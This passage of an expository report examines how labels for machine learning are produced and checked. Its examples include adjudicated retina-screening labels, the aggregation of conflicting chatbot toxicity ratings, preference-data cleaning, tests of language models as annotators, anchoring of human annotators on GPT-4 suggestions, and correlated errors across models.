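The new model detected moderate or worse disease better than an earlier one, with an AUC of 0.986 compared with 0.942 on the specialists' agreed labels. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Krause and colleagues conclude that a small set of adjudicated labels allows substantial improvement. But the new model also had more training images, higher resolution and a newer design, so we can't credit the whole gain to the specialists' labels. Measuring the effect of those labels on tuning would require two otherwise identical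 models, one tuned on adjudicated labels and one on majority votes.

The study does show clearly how the specialists' labels affected the test. Raising the image resolution increased the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when the model was scored against the labels the specialists agreed on after discussion. The same change improved the result by less than 1% when the model was scored against their majority vote from before the discussion, a difference due entirely to the test labels.

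A model can find real disease that the test labels miss. Before their discussion, the three specialists' majority vote missed 11.9% of the cases they later agreed were moderate or worse. Suppose 100 eyes in a test have the disease, but the labels come from a majority vote that finds only 88 of them. An old model that finds the same 88 looks perfect, while a better model that finds all 100 seems to have made 12 false alarms, so the team would keep the worse model.

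Better test and tuning labels can therefore improve a model indirectly, by helping developers choose the right changes. The agreed labels also made the retina model's scores more precise, which made it easier to tell a real improvement from chance.

Adjudication also changed the specialists' standards. Some had been applying a different rule for a related condition. The written definitions were also unclear about some cases between moderate and severe disease, so some of the original disagreement came from the guidelines. The specialists agreed on more precise definitions during the discussion.

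### Chatbots trained on conflicting ratings

For chatbots, how ratings are combined can matter more than who gives them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 replies to prompts about gender. About three people rated each reply, on a five-point scale. The researchers used the ratings to train seven open language models with direct preference optimisation, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' new replies from 0 to 1.

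| How the researchers combined the toxicity ratings | Average reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings for each reply | 0.229 |
| Took the majority vote and broke ties at random | 0.158 |
| Took one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only replies with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity about 53% more than majority voting does, but their results support a narrower conclusion, that discarding ratings is wasteful. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it hides disagreement (ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3).

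Majority voting was also at a disadvantage. Two people who give different ratings always tie, and three people choosing among five options often do, so the "majority" was frequently a random choice. That would explain why it did hardly better than taking one person's rating. The unanimous group would have contained only about 260 of the 1,761 replies, because people disagreed about roughly 85% of them. A fair test of dropping contested items would compare training sets of the same size.

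The rating scale had a smaller effect. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The researchers created the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, and removed neutral ratings from the two-point version. The comparison therefore shows the loss from simplifying ratings after collecting them, but not how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

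To test how the choice of raters affects a model, the researchers trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Raters within each group still disagreed a lot, with alphas for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

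These scores can't show which model served its raters best. GPT-4o-mini applied the same definition of toxicity to every model, so a model that learned a more permissive group's standard would score worse. The researchers also didn't measure whether the trained models remained helpful, and an evasive reply could get a very low toxicity score.

### Cleaning preference data by cause

A project can try to correct annotators' mistakes while leaving differences of opinion alone. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, tried this on the preference dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They used eight reward models, trained on other data, to score the replies in each pair, then sorted the pairs by how many of the models ranked the replies the same way as the human label.

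| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Share of pairs | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | Flipped the label |
| One to three | 18.7% | Removed pairs from the harmlessness part and kept the rest |
| Four to seven | 37.2% | Kept the label |
| All eight | 37.1% | Kept the label |

These rules were based on a closer look at 160 pairs. Three new annotators judged each pair, gave their reasons, and could say that both replies were good or both were bad. The more reward models disagreed with the original label, the more often the new annotators disagreed with it too. This is evidence that the committee was finding real problems, because the annotators' judgements did not come from the reward models.

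The original label was a plain mistake in 64% of the pairs where the new annotators and the whole committee rejected it. In one such pair, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities, but the original annotator preferred the reply that suggested board games again. When the new annotators disagreed among themselves, the most common causes were different thresholds for a good reply (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions of taste (28%). Pairs with two bad replies were common in the harmlessness part, so the researchers removed some of them.

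If the sample is representative, plain mistakes that the whole committee rejected make up at most 64% of 7.1%, or about 4.5% of the dataset. The other groups may contain more mistakes. Even so, 4.5% is far below the 39% of labels that *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* counts as noisy, probably because many of those labels reflect close calls and differences of opinion.

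Yeh and colleagues then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the original data and another on the cleaned data. GPT-4o compared the two models' replies to 100 prompts and judged the reply from the model trained on cleaned data to be better or equally good 77% of the time. None of the ten other cleaning methods they tried did as well. Most of those methods flipped or removed labels without regard to the cause.

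The researchers also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% with the original data to 83% with the cleaned data. However, each model appears to have been tested on its own version of the test set, and cleaning a test set can raise a score by itself. Suppose a model scores 72% on the original test, and agrees with 25% of the labels that the committee unanimously rejects and 50% of those that the cleaning removes. The same cleaning would raise its score to about 78% without any further training. Both rates are assumptions, but the example shows that much of an 11-point gain could come from changing the test.

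The comparison by GPT-4o avoids that problem but may have a related one. If GPT-4o and the committee both rate certain kinds of reply higher, such as longer ones, then cleaning the data with the committee will move the chatbot towards replies that GPT-4o rates highly. The client's own staff could check this by comparing replies from the two chatbots without knowing which model wrote which.

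## When a language model is the annotator or the reviewer

Yeh and colleagues used reward models as reviewers to clean preference data, with the models determining which human labels to flip or remove. Language models also work as annotators. They cost little, don't get tired, and can relabel the whole dataset when a client changes a rule. A model also tends to apply one reading of the guidelines throughout, while a team of 40 contractors may apply several. This consistency helps only if the reading is right, because a wrong reading produces a pattern of mistakes that a model trained on the labels can learn.

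### Dividing the work

In the simplest arrangement, a model suggests labels and people correct them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what sentences reveal about their speakers, had people label the sentences before seeing the model's answers, so those answers couldn't influence theirs. An expert then settled the disagreements. The model produced some correct labels that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who remarked that something didn't look vegetarian. But an expert who sees only disagreements won't find mistakes that people and the model both made.

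Other projects have several models vote and send people only the uncertain cases. Honnibal (2026), in *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP*, describes a workflow for marking names in text, such as people, companies and products:

1. Three to five open models mark the names.
2. A version of the Dawid–Skene method estimates how reliable each model is, and gives every marked phrase a probable label.
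3. A coding agent writes rules and word lists, which act as an extra annotator.
4. People answer quick yes-or-no questions, the method recalculates the labels, and people review whatever is still uncertain.

The combined models and rules matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one small dataset and beat it on another, at a twenty-fifth of the running cost. After people spent 10 to 20 minutes on the most uncertain examples, the data had 50–60% fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol's labels. Honnibal's company, Explosion, sells annotation tools, and the post promotes its platform. According to the post, the Dawid–Skene method can give mixed results without some gold labels, and most commercial providers forbid customers to use their models' output to train smaller ones.

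### The alternative annotator test

Before replacing people with a model, a project needs to know whether the model is about as good as they are. Accuracy against the majority label doesn't settle this, because individual annotators don't always match the majority either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each person in turn:

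1. At least three people and the model label a random sample of items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. Leave out one person. For each item, count how many of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and how many gave the same label as the person left out.
3. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
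4. The model beats that person if a statistical test supports $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for everyone, with a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

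Suppose the person left out is Priya, and there are 100 items. The model is closer to the other annotators on 8 items, Priya is closer on 12, and they tie on 80, so $\rho^f = 0.88$ and $\rho^h = 0.92$. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{(\rho^h - \rho^f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, here about 0.45. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, $t$ is about −2.5 and the p-value is about 0.008, so the model beats Priya even though she was closer to the others more often. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the p-value is about 0.09 and the model does not beat her. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough for its price, and a project that wants to know whether it is better than people should set $\varepsilon$ to zero.

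Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, and small models from Meta and Mistral. All six date from 2024 and are well behind current models. The table shows the results when the models were given instructions but no examples. Two could not process images.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
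| WAX | Say how two associated words are related | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assess a chatbot's emotional support for queer young people | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compare two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled annotators | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Label the sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
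| SummEval | Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled annotators | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Give the star rating that a review implies | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 skilled annotators | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |

Adding four worked examples to the instructions helped most models, and two then passed on SummEval. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labelling, with any kind of instructions. GPT-4o matched the majority there on 68% of items, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%. Most items had labels from only about two experts, so leaving one out left a single person to compare with, which makes it hard for any model to pass.

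### What the test assumes about the people

The test treats the remaining annotators' labels as a stand-in for the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, no model can do better on their test than one that always gives the majority label. Suppose again that three annotators all take "helpful" to mean "more informative" when the client means "safer". A model that shared their misreading would pass the test, but one that understood the client would fail because it would disagree with all three.

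Careless annotators also make the test easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend using experts where possible and ask researchers to publish the annotators' agreement with the result.

A model can also do well by matching how often people use each label. On one part of SummEval, people gave the top score 89% of the time. Only the Mistral model passed, because it gave the top score about as often, while the other models gave it about 30% of the time. Yet Mistral's scores across the dataset hardly correlated with people's scores. Weighting rare labels more heavily reduces this problem.

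The test also requires each person to label enough of the same items, which rules out many preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if the swap is very unlikely to raise disagreement ($1-\alpha$) by more than 10%.

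Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of 201 combinations when told to reason step by step, and in 47% when each model used the instructions that suited it best. The second figure is slightly inflated because each model had up to five chances to pass. The task mattered more than the model: every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people's alpha was 0.90 and no model kept it above 0.61.

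One dataset, the small photographs that Peterson and colleagues used, had gold labels, and people labelled it with 94% accuracy on average. Nine combinations of model and instructions were at least this accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right.

The test is less informative about preferences. Alpha among human annotators was below 0.2 on most of the preference datasets, and in simulations even random labels could pass once it fell below 0.1. A model can also pass by siding with the majority, much as Zhang's model judge picked winners on pairs that annotators disagreed about. On a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. Only one of them also passed in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three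 failed among Latinx annotators.

### Predicting experts' judgements

Specialist judgement is a harder case because experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

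At first, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. To get clearer labels, Baig and colleagues kept comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

They estimated that another expert would match these labels 77% of the time. For each proposal, they drew a score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person who gave the label, then checked whether the same proposal scored higher. In the 50 pairs where one of those researchers had scored both proposals, comparing that researcher's two scores directly gave 83% agreement.

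The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. The others scored close to chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though those two were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing.

The failures were partly systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it was right on about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Reversing the order of two proposals could also move the probability a model gave by up to 25 points.

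A low score on TASTE shows that a model disagrees with these researchers, but they could be wrong about which research will succeed.

### People who see the model's label first

Model labels can still depend on the model after a human checks them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators labelled 200 passages from conversations in New York about health and Covid vaccines, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labelled each passage. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

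| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (text suggestions) |
| Average time per passage | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

People who saw suggestions were more confident but not faster, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were useful. Telling them the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Highlighting the suggestions in advance produced the most unanimous labels.

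Some of the labels that people adopted may have been right. With 20 themes to remember, a suggestion can help an annotator notice one they overlooked, as happened in *WhoSaidIt*. The experiment has no independent standard to show how often this happened. But a study that used the assisted labels would have reached different conclusions about the conversations, since the theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 passages without suggestions and in 19 with them. GPT-4 would also look far more accurate when measured against the assisted labels than against the labels of people who worked alone.

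Seeing the same suggestion also raises agreement between annotators. Suppose two people working alone would each match the model on 70% of two-way labels, and would match each other on 70%. Now each accepts the model's label without further thought on a random 80% of items and labels the rest independently. They agree whenever both accept, which is 64% of the time, and on 70% of the remaining items:

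$$0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.70 = 0.892$$

If the two labels are equally common, kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.78, although neither person understands the task any better. Agreement with the model rises from 70% to 94%. A project that reports agreement after this kind of review should therefore have some people label a random sample without seeing the suggestions. It can then check whether the overturned labels were mostly changed in the same direction.

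Other annotators have accepted suggestions less readily. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students accepted about 70% of the suggestions in each of two rounds and corrected many of the rest. The steady rate suggests that they did not become more trusting with practice, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted labels they would have chosen unaided.

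Supervisors can also correct a model by rewriting its instructions, but they may not be able to tell whether this helps. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) had 20 people label data with a model and repeatedly revise their instructions to it, with no gold labels to check against. After four or more rounds, only nine had made the labels more accurate.

### Why several models may agree

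Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a label is right than agreement between two people working independently, because developers train their models on much of the same text and sometimes build one model from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate overall. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

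Besides sharing training data, models may make the same mistakes because some wrong answers are tempting, and these answers might mislead people too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. Voting could not remove these mistakes. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less often than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

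Models may also interpret the guidelines in the same way as each other but differently from people. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama had an average F1 of 0.62 against each other, but only 0.47 and 0.44 against people who had seen no suggestions. A team that checked one model against the other would have overestimated how well both matched human annotators.

This is a problem for workflows like Explosion's, which use disagreement among models to decide what people should review. Suppose three models each mislabel 20% of items in a task with two possible labels. The table compares a case in which their mistakes are independent with one in which all three are wrong together on 10% of items and make their other mistakes independently.

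| | Independent mistakes | Half of each model's mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which all three models agree | 52% | 73% |
| Wrong labels among those items | 1.5% | 14% |
| Wrong labels left in the dataset after people correct every split vote | 0.8% | 10% |

The models agree more often in the second case, so the project looks cheaper and more reliable, but it keeps over ten times as many wrong labels. The Dawid–Skene method would not fix this, since it also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. To find the problem, people would have to label some of the unanimous items without seeing the votes. In a random sample of 100 such items, careful annotators would find about 14 mistakes in the second case and one or two in the first.
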